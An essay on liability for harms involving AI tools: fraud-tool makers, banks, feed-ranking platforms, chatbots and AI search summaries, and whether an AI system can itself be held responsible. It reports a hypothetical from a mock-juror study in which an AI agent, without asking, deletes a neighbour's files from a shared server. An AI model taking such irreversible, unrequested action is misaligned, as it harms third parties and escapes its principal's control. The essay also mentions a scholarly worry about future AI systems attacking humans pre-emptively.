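American regulators tried to hold a developer of AI tools responsible in 2024. Rytr sold a writing assistant with a feature that generated customer reviews. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, accused Rytr of giving its subscribers the means to deceive shoppers. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, and the commission alleged that the feature had almost no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and in December the commission banned it from selling any review-writing service for 20 years, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* recounts.

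The ban lasted a year. In December 2025 the commission set it aside under a new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against it. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners accepted that a supplier can answer for its customers' deception in at least three situations:

- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
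- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive.

The commissioners found that the complaint against Rytr fitted none of these. An honest customer could use the feature to draft a genuine review, and the original complaint had not alleged that anyone published false reviews or that Rytr knew about it. The commissioners also cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had told the agency to set aside orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

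Ferguson had argued that the case against Rytr would apply equally to the makers of pencils, paper and printers. The comparison is only partly fair, because Rytr had records of how many reviews its subscribers generated, while a pencil maker never learns what its customers write. But those records could not show whether a review was false or whether anyone had posted it, so on the facts alleged the commission had reasonable grounds to reverse itself.

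A test based on knowledge gives developers a reason not to check how their tools are used. The phrase "reason to know" reduces that incentive but leaves room for dispute, such as over how many reviews a subscriber could legitimately need. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes the reversal as a shift in focus from tools that people can misuse to the people who publish fake reviews.

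The toolmaker also has to be identified before anyone can pursue it. Even a much stricter version of the FTC's rule would probably not have helped after the theft from Arup, because the developer is unknown.

### Charging whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply

The alternative is to assign the loss to whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost, whether or not they deserve blame. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this principle famous in 1970. Suppose a type of fraud costs bank customers £5 per thousand payments. The bank could stop it with checks that cost £2 per thousand payments, while the developer of the criminals' software would have to spend £20. The bank saves £2 by skipping the checks if customers bear the loss, but saves £3 by running them if it bears the loss itself.

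Banks are a natural candidate for responsibility because stolen money usually passes through them, whatever method the thief used. They can sometimes freeze the money even after the victim has paid. In 2025 an FBI team asked banks to freeze the proceeds of 3,900 frauds, and the banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved.

Since October 2024, Britain has applied something close to this principle to *authorised push payment* (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks people into sending the money themselves. Banks and other payment firms must reimburse eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. Firms can refuse customers who were not careful enough, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist, and they can deduct up to £100 from a claim.

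The regulator first proposed a cap of £415,000 and lowered it after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. The lower cap still covers more than 99% of reimbursable claims. But the rule excludes international payments, transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges and all but the smallest businesses, so it would not have covered Arup even if the theft had happened in London.

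Frontier Economics evaluated the first year of the reimbursement scheme for the Payment Systems Regulator. It found that the seasonally adjusted monthly value of authorised push payment (APP) fraud was about 21% lower than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. Victims recovered 65% of their losses, up from 54%. The 65% includes scams that the scheme doesn't cover. For claims that it does cover, the regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* puts the figure at 97%.

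The rule applied to every bank at once, so the evaluators had no unaffected group for comparison and looked instead at which banks improved. Before the rule, receiving banks generally paid nothing, even if criminals favoured their accounts. The fraud rate fell by between 52% and 94% at the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments, and by at most 23% at the five with the lowest rates. This is the pattern to expect if the new liability was working, although firms with unusually bad figures often improve somewhat anyway.

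Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million. Some fraud also seems to have moved to international payments, where losses rose by £39 million. If the rule caused all of that rise, and if scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule probably paid for itself, because fraud would otherwise have grown. That seems likely, but the firm's figures do not establish it.

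More recent data are also mixed. Victims received £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly amount so far (Plenitude Consulting, *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard*, 2026). Some of that money may be for older scams, since victims of investment fraud can take more than a year to report it.

Critics had predicted that customers would grow careless once they expected refunds. The evaluators found no sign of this, but only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed, so the prediction has barely been tested.

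A better objection is that banks may not always be the firms that can prevent fraud most cheaply. About 69% of APP frauds by number, and 30% by value, begin on online platforms. A platform may have seen the fake advertisement, the account behind it and many complaints, while the bank sees a customer who insists on making a payment. Meta's experience in China suggests that platforms can do a lot about fraud when they choose to, and the Payment Systems Regulator itself wants technology and telecoms firms to do much more. If the aim is to charge whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply, the British rule probably leaves out some of the right firms.

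### Responsibility beyond developers and deployers

These cases don't refute Premise 2, because blaming the criminal doesn't reduce the blame that others deserve. If Reuters' account is right, Meta deserves blame for letting probable fraudsters keep buying advertisements, no matter how guilty the fraudsters are or how a court might divide the fault. A developer can share responsibility in the same way when it knows what a customer is doing, or when it omits an inexpensive safeguard against an obvious misuse. Rytr's case shows how much evidence is needed to establish that a developer shares responsibility.

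The claim that developers and deployers are responsible is too narrow for fraud. The British banks that now repay victims neither built nor deployed the tools used to deceive those victims. Many of the banks did nothing blameworthy, and their responsibility is purely legal. A law that bound only developers and deployers would have missed the banks that received the stolen money, where fraud fell most once they had to pay for it.

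## Recommendation systems that promote harmful material

In the fraud cases, a criminal chose the victim. When a social media feed shows a child a dangerous video, software has picked the video from a huge number of candidates, and usually nobody at the company has chosen either the video or the child. If premise 2 holds here, the human choice came earlier, when someone decided what the software would select for.

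### How a feed puts posts in order

A *recommendation system* is software that selects items for each user and puts them in order. The company that runs a large platform has usually built the system as well, so it is both developer and deployer. Many platforms use *engagement-based ranking*. For each post it might show, the system predicts how likely the user is to react in various ways, such as liking it or commenting on it. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

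score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, and each w is the number of points that reaction is worth. In April 2023, Twitter (renamed X that July) predicted ten kinds of reaction, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

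The probabilities depend on how people behave, but the company chooses the weights. Suppose a like is worth 1 point, an emoji reaction is worth 5, and the system is ranking three posts for one user.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of an emoji reaction | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 30 | Score if a comment is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's wedding photo | 40% | 10% | 2% | 1.50 | 1.00 |
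| A soup recipe | 20% | 6% | 1% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| An insult aimed at a political party | 5% | 4% | 5% | 1.75 | 0.50 |

With the same user, posts and predictions, the insult ranks first when a comment is worth 30 points and last when it is worth 5. It ranks above the photo whenever a comment is worth more than about 22 points. Whoever sets the value of a comment therefore decides which of the two posts this user sees first, without having seen either.

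### Facebook's weights in 2018

The larger comment weight in the example comes from Facebook. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to worse well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to describe how the company measured success in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a substantial comment or message 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

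Nieman Lab (2021) reported that Facebook gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like because it took them as a sign of a stronger emotional impression. According to the Californian broadcaster KEYT, staff based the weights on experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and estimated how many extra posts people would write as a result. The weights therefore reflected what kept people posting, which was a commercial as well as a social concern because comments, likes and reshares had all declined during 2017.

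The change partly worked. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly. It also seems to have rewarded anger. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn that its most divisive posts were the ones spreading. A Polish political party estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Both had reasons to blame Facebook, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic and the party would not want to be blamed for its own negative posts. But Facebook's own researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

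### Experiments that change the ranking

People argued about politics before recommendation systems existed, so complaints and memos cannot show how much the ranking contributed. Several research teams have tried to isolate its effect.

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Each participant rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list a tweet came from. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings normally vary, and researchers often call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.) Participants also felt slightly worse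 about the opposing side after reading the algorithm's selection.

Participants liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what people said they wanted to see, the selection became less angry and less partisan. Much of this improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking tweets by what people say they want might therefore make feeds calmer but more one-sided.

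In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether changing people's feeds affects their attitudes afterwards. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign and installed a browser extension that re-ordered their feeds for a week. A language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them down for some participants and added more of them for others. On a 100-degree scale, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than a comparison group did, while those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes, but the true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice as large as estimated.

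Other experiments have found little or no effect on polarisation. *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which just under 9,000 people used an imitation of YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect in the short term. An earlier draft, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), explains that participants watched up to five videos in one sitting, so the design could not test years of exposure or effects on unusually susceptible people. Experiments run with Meta around the 2020 election also found that chronological feeds and the removal of reshares had no effect on polarisation.

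These results may conflict less than they seem to. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggests that changing how much people see of each political side has little effect, while reducing hostile content has some.

Another explanation is that an algorithm's effects persist after it is turned off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative views on policy and current events, but people who switched the other way did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Neither switch affected how much people disliked the opposing party.

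*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of alternative rankings, assigned 9,386 people to ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. Together the alternatives reduced an index of partisan dislike by a very small amount, about 0.03 standard deviations. Use of X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while use of Facebook fell by about 22 seconds. Participants reported slightly worse experiences online, and their well-being did not change.

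Ranking clearly affects what people see and how they feel while reading it. It probably has a small effect on political hostility, at least over weeks or months. But a small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a few people, and these experiments were mostly about adults' politics. They offer little help to American courts now deciding whether platforms have injured particular children.

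### Whether a recommendation is the platform's own conduct

For most of the internet's history, US courts have dismissed suits against online services over harmful material before reaching the evidence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. The law predates personalised feeds and does not mention recommendations.

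Platforms argue that Section 230 protects their recommendations because choosing and arranging other people's material is what a publisher does. The federal appeals court in New York accepted this argument in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a suit by victims of Hamas attacks who said that Facebook had recommended the group's posts. Plaintiffs reply that they are suing over the platform's own recommendation, not the user's post. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but decided the case without doing so.

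Plaintiffs won their most important appellate victory in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's algorithm had put a video of the challenge on her "For You" page. Her mother alleged that the company knew about the challenge and still recommended such videos to children. A trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, but the federal appeals court in Philadelphia revived most of it. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, and that Section 230 protects a platform only against claims over other people's expression. It added that the answer might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video herself.

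The appeals court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a ruling that platforms had welcomed. In it, the Supreme Court described curating a feed as expressive activity, which the First Amendment protects from government interference. The appeals court reasoned that if curation is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is under Section 230 too.

A serious objection to this argument is that a platform can claim protection under both the First Amendment and Section 230 without contradicting itself. Newspapers express themselves by selecting other people's letters, and Congress wrote Section 230 to protect online services that make that kind of selection. *Moody* also left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, which is roughly how engagement-based ranking works. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Richmond sided with the platforms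 in a case about Facebook's algorithm, so the outcome still depends partly on where a family sues.

Platforms also warn that liability for recommendations would make them suppress lawful speech. A company that fears lawsuits over self-harm videos may stop recommending anything about suicide, including advice from people who have recovered. This is a real risk, greatest if courts judge recommendations one video at a time and smaller if they examine general choices, such as whether to recommend strangers' videos to ten-year-olds. The Section 230 defence is harder to apply in the suits over injuries linked to chatbots, because the company's own model generates the text.

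### The social media addiction trials

The plaintiffs in the addiction cases have tried to avoid the dispute over content by objecting to how the platforms work. They object to features such as endless feeds and Snapchat's "Snapstreaks", which count the days in a row that two friends have exchanged messages. Their theory does not depend on what any particular post contained.

The first Los Angeles trial was a *bellwether*, a test case that helps both sides judge what many similar claims are worth. On 25 March 2026 the jury found against Meta and Google's YouTube, a day after a New Mexico jury had returned a verdict against Meta (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)). The Los Angeles plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. The award was $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. That is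 a trivial sum for either company, but thousands of similar awards would add up to a substantial one.

Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the plaintiff had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The argument has some merit, since an endless feed of dull posts would not hook many teenagers. But Meta's ranking system selects which posts a teenager sees, so it is hard to blame either the content or the design alone. The judge refused on 9 June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta and YouTube both appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026), and a higher court could still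 accept the Section 230 defence.

Some of the companies' harshest critics also dislike the verdicts. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company that put growth ahead of users' safety, but warns readers against celebrating.

Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, were to be the defendants in the second Los Angeles trial. Meta settled during jury selection on 30 October, leaving only Snap, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. The settlement does not show whether Meta was at fault, since companies sometimes pay to avoid a trial they expect to win. Law360's *Stakes Are High In Meta Bellwether Social Media Trial* describes a separate federal case against Meta, brought by US states, as potentially worth a trillion dollars.

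Congress has not settled what duties platforms have toward children. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that a Senate bill would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing features that increase minors' engagement, but the House passed a bill without that duty.

### Choosing the objective but not the post

Nobody at TikTok decided that Nylah Anderson should see a choking video, and nobody at Facebook decided to make Polish politics nastier. This lack of intent makes both companies less blameworthy than someone who means to cause harm, but it does not settle premise 3, which concerns whether they could have known of the risk and reduced it. A company that ranks billions of posts cannot foresee each harmful one, but it can learn what kind of material its ranking weights tend to promote.

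Facebook's conduct seems easier to defend before it had that evidence than after. Zuckerberg's bet in January 2018 was defensible, even though he did not publicize the commercial motive. The warnings began that summer, when many users told Facebook's data scientists that the quality of their feeds had fallen. In April 2019 one data scientist proposed limiting posts that reached people through long chains of reshares. Another proposal was to remove the boost for posts that the system expected people to keep resharing. Early tests of this second idea on political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted it for those subjects in spring 2020.

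Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to apply the change more widely. According to Stepanov's memo, he was open to testing it but would not launch it if it meant a material loss of the interactions the 2018 formula rewarded. So Facebook knew of the risk, had a partial remedy that worked, and declined to extend it because it might reduce engagement. This strongly supports premise 3, at least for the spread of false content, but the evidence that Facebook made whole countries angrier is much weaker.

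Facebook's replies have some force. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told Hagey and Horwitz that any algorithm risks promoting content that some users find objectionable or harmful, and that the company had a team working to reduce the damage. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, pointed out that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The experiments partly support Stone, because changing a feed has so far had little or no effect on those divisions. But the mixed evidence about polarisation does not excuse Facebook for the problems it measured itself.

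The evidence on premise 3 is more contested for children. In the states' case against Meta, a former insider testified that Zuckerberg had ignored calls to put children's safety first while Meta publicly praised its own safety practices (Law360, *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*). This is one witness's account, given for the states. If it is accurate, Meta was warned about children as well as about politics.

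Platforms also argue that users choose what they see. People decide whom to follow, and earlier research cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through their own subscriptions or links from other sites. This is a good reply to the claim that algorithms drag unwilling people towards extremism, but a weaker one when a ten-year-old watches a video she never searched for. Even for adults, a click is poor evidence of what they would choose on reflection, since Twitter's users valued the political tweets it recommended less than the tweets they would have seen without the recommendations.

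Users' choices also depend on the algorithm more than the reply implies. The X users that Gauthier and colleagues studied chose to follow the activists after the algorithm had shown them those accounts. A law that let everyone turn off ranking would give these users another choice, but most would probably keep following the same accounts. This is one argument for making platforms assess the risks of a ranking system before they launch it.

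## Whether an AI system can itself be held responsible

Unlike a recommendation system, an AI agent can take actions that nobody requested, which makes it more tempting to blame the agent itself. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote an example for an experiment with mock jurors. A restaurant owner shares a web server with a neighbour who sells electronics online. The restaurant's website is slow, so the owner gives an AI agent the server's password and asks it to fix the site, without mentioning the neighbour's files. The agent finds that the server is full. Because food complaints must be resolved within two days, it assumes that order and delivery records more than a week old are useless and deletes them without asking. Most of the records belong to the neighbour, who loses $100,000.

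Nobody told the agent to delete anything, but according to premise 4, it still cannot be held responsible for the loss. Whether premise 4 is true depends on what responsibility requires, and the moral and legal requirements differ.

### Control, understanding and reasons

Philosophers usually set three conditions for blame. The person must have had control over the act, which excludes someone a crowd pushes through a shop window. They must have understood what they were doing, or been able to find out. They must also be able to respond to reasons, a condition John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Roughly, a person meets this condition if a good enough reason would have led them to act differently. Unlike a sleepwalker, a speeding driver who would have braked for a child meets it.

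The agent in the example arguably meets all three conditions to some degree. It could have compressed the files or asked for more storage, and nobody approved its choice to delete them. A 2026 model can explain why deleting unfamiliar files from a shared server is risky. If the restaurant owner had mentioned the neighbour's shop, the agent would probably have left those records alone.

But Fischer and Ravizza require a fairly consistent response to reasons, including moral ones, and AI systems are often inconsistent. A model that gives sensible advice about deleting files may ignore that advice halfway through a long task, or behave differently when someone rewords the request. People who blame someone also normally expect regret or an attempt to put things right. An agent can write an apology, but it may have no memory of the deletion in its next session, and it owns nothing it could use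 to compensate the neighbour. Philosophers disagree about whether a being must be conscious to deserve blame, and nobody knows whether any AI system is conscious.

As a claim about blame, premise 4 is therefore probably true of today's agents, but it is not obvious, and better systems could make it false. Even then, most of the responsibility claim would still hold. In the example, the developer could easily have made the agent ask before deleting files, and failing to do so would be just as careless if the agent also deserved some blame. Similarly, a fraudster's guilt does not excuse a platform that knowingly sells him ads.

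### What the law adds

*Legal personhood* is the capacity to have rights and duties in law, such as owning property, making contracts and being sued. A legislature can give it to things that nobody would blame. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with human guardians to act for it. So the law could make an AI system legally answerable without settling whether it can be morally responsible.

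The difficulties are practical, since a victim needs a defendant who can pay. *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from the Children's Advocacy Institute urging California's governor to sign an AI liability bill, points out that AI has no bank accounts or liability insurance. Even if the neighbour won a judgment against the agent, the neighbour could not collect any money from it.

The law also tries to deter carelessness. A fine deters a company because its managers and owners lose money, but an AI agent has no money to lose. An agent might behave more carefully if its developer told it that mistakes would lead to its deletion, but the developer could get the same effect by training it to be careful. Retraining a faulty agent is a repair, which the developer has to carry out and pay for. The threat of a lawsuit is useful mainly because it gives the developer a reason to make that repair.

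### The comparison with corporations

A legislature could remove these legal obstacles by requiring every agent to have insurance or money of its own. The law already treats companies, which are also non-human, this way. A company can own property, sign contracts and pay damages, and many people think it can deserve blame as well.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List compares AI systems to corporations. He argues that a corporation can be a responsible agent if it can make moral judgments about its choices and act on them, has access to the relevant information, and controls what it does. A corporation can meet these conditions through its procedures, even when no single employee decided on the harmful act, so List sees no reason in principle why software could not meet them too.

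He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their developers have built them to function as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers the liability to someone else. So although he defends machine responsibility, his proposal would often make a person or firm liable.

The comparison between AI systems and corporations is weakest on deterrence. A fine on a corporation affects some of the people in it, but an AI system has no shareholders who would demand better behaviour after a fine. A legal scholar quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of the same California bill, says that a corporation's rights and obligations trace back to human agency, and that truly autonomous AI would challenge this arrangement. The legal benefits of treating corporations as persons may therefore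 not carry over to software, though this does not refute List's argument about blame.

In its 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study several ways to compensate people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One option for the long run was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission did not adopt it. By 2020 the Parliament's own position was that AI systems have no legal personality.

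In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for AI legal rights for a different reason. They worry that humans and future AI systems with their own goals will each have reason to attack first, even though both would do better at peace. They propose letting such systems own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them, so that both sides would gain more from continuing to trade than from fighting.

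Their proposal aims to prevent conflict with systems more capable than today's, not to decide who pays for deleted records. It is still relevant to premise 4, because an AI system with property could pay damages and would have something to lose. If such systems existed, the practical objections to suing them would be much weaker.

### Personhood as a shield

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant gave the best-known reply to proposals to make AI systems legal persons in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accept that legislatures could do this but argue against it. They worry mainly that people would use an artificial person to avoid the consequences of their own conduct. A firm could assign its riskiest work to an AI system with few assets, and the only defendant available to a victim would be unable to pay.

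Their precedent is the International Tin Council, which governments set up to stabilise the price of tin. The council ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. English courts ruled that its creditors could not sue the member governments, because the council was a separate legal person.

Supporters of personhood can answer that the law should require each AI system to carry enough insurance. That would protect victims, but the developer or deployer would pay the premiums, and a legislature could more simply require those firms to insure themselves. Personhood would then add little except another defendant for the firms to blame. This objection is convincing for current systems, which earn and own nothing. It is weaker against Salib and Goldstein's proposal, in which AI systems would have their own income, though someone would still have to decide who pays when a system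 causes more damage than it can afford.

### An airline and its chatbot

The case critics of the industry cite most often involved a small sum. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could book a flight at the normal price and apply for the airline's bereavement discount afterwards. Employees later explained that the airline did not accept such late applications. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online small-claims body, which decided it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

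Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from the chatbot or an ordinary page. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees.

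Rivers seems to have used the phrase "separate legal entity" to describe what Air Canada's argument implied, though later accounts often attribute it to the airline. One is the BBC report reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), another analysis of the California bill. Rivers clearly rejected the idea that a chatbot can be held responsible in place of its owner, but the case is only modest evidence that companies are trying to shift responsibility this way. As a small-claims decision, it also does not bind other courts.

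Security expert Bruce Schneier generalizes from the case in *AI and Liability* (2026), arguing that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it, so that a company answers for an AI writer's errors as it would for a human writer's. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace people with software to escape liability.

The point about incentives is good, but the analogy could help companies more than Schneier intends. Employers can sometimes avoid liability when an employee acts far outside the job, and a company might argue that an agent that deleted a stranger's files did the same. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the company's website, which makes that argument harder to make.

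### Google's summaries in Munich

The website analogy works well for a chatbot that misstates a company's own policy, but less obviously for a system that writes about strangers. In May 2026 a German regional court, LG München I (2026), considered Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. When someone searched for the name of a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", the overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It had confused the publisher and a subsidiary with unrelated companies. The first source it cited, an article by a law firm, mentioned neither the publisher nor the subsidiary.

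The publishers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed the publishers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text.

Google argued that it had not adopted the overview's contents as its own, and that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges held that the overview was Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure, and above all because it made claims that none of the linked pages contained. They held Google responsible for the results because it had introduced the AI and only it had influence over the algorithms.

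PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* highlights another of the judges' reasons, which bears most directly on premise 4. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, people harmed by less obvious falsehoods would have no adequate remedy. When the judges looked for someone to answer for the statement, they considered Google and the websites but never the AI system.

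The judges applied a German rule under which a person who causes an unlawful interference can be ordered to stop, whether or not they were at fault. Google could therefore lose without having been negligent, though its handling of the complaints may well deserve criticism. The publishers obtained an injunction against most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but no damages.

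The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion, which did not express any person's conviction. This is compatible with their calling the summary Google's own statement, because a company can be answerable for what its machine produces even if no one there believes it.

The Munich ruling is not final, as Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google would appeal. German courts also agree less than Vetrugno (2026) suggests in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, which cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as converging on the same result. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a Berlin court declined to attribute AI search summaries to the operator four days after the Munich judgment, reasoning that users understand them as summaries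 of other people's websites. The Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, so both rulings can stand for now. Germany's highest civil court may settle some of the disagreement, because the Hamm judges allowed an appeal to it.

If the Munich approach prevails, the cost to Google could be large. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of overviews and calculates that Google produces 16,000 faulty summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes every search produces an overview. Most errors also harm nobody. Even so, Google could not have a person check each summary, so it would have to make the system more reliable or show overviews less often.

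### The defence that California abolished

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316*, which the governor signed in October 2025, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The bill was largely preventive. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used this defence successfully, and the Assembly committee doubted it would work. The Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored the bill, still thought the bill worth passing because, without it, wealthy companies could spend years litigating the point.

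TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood the aim but feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The Senate then added a passage that preserves every other affirmative defence and lets defendants still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or entity.

Suppose the electronics seller sued the agent's developer in California. The developer could not argue that the agent made the decision and is therefore to blame. But it could argue that the seller's records were already corrupted, so the deletion caused no loss. It could try to show that no careful developer would have foreseen the deletion. It could also point out that the seller ignored two emails recommending backups, and that the restaurant owner handed over the password without mentioning the other files.

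The statute bars defendants from arguing that an AI agent acted on its own, but they can still argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do. These two defences are very close. An earlier analysis, quoted by the Assembly committee, had expected the bill to rule out claims that an AI system acted unforeseeably, but because of the Senate's amendment, it does not. A suit against OpenAI already relies on the section, so a court may soon have to distinguish the two defences.

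The law prevents a company from shifting blame to its product, but it is narrower than some of its supporters' language suggests. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case, so the law does not guarantee that anyone will be liable. The Assembly committee rejected TechNet's claim that the bill risked creating strict liability.

### Where mock jurors put the blame

Jurors may blame an AI system even when the law does not let them hold it liable. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person judged two of four invented cases, each with a victim, a user and a company that had both developed and deployed the AI system. Besides the deleted records, the cases involved a faked kidnapping call, a weight-loss plan that ended in kidney damage, and an unpublished novel that leaked because an editor uploaded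 it to an AI tool.

In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once. Participants assigned it some fault in almost 40% of answers about the novel and 37% of those about the deleted records, but in only 16% for the kidnapping call and under 10% for the diet. One participant gave the agent that deleted the records 65% of the fault and its maker none, because the company was not directly involved in the deletion.

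In this experiment, participants who thought that everyday AI systems could plan, control themselves or feel were at most slightly more likely to assign fault to the AI. This gives little support to some critics of AI hype, who expect people to blame machines because they imagine that machines have minds. But the questions about these abilities concerned products such as ChatGPT, and participants may have pictured the systems in the cases differently.

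In the second phase, the researchers told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Three people who had given identical answers about the leaked novel show how differently this could go:

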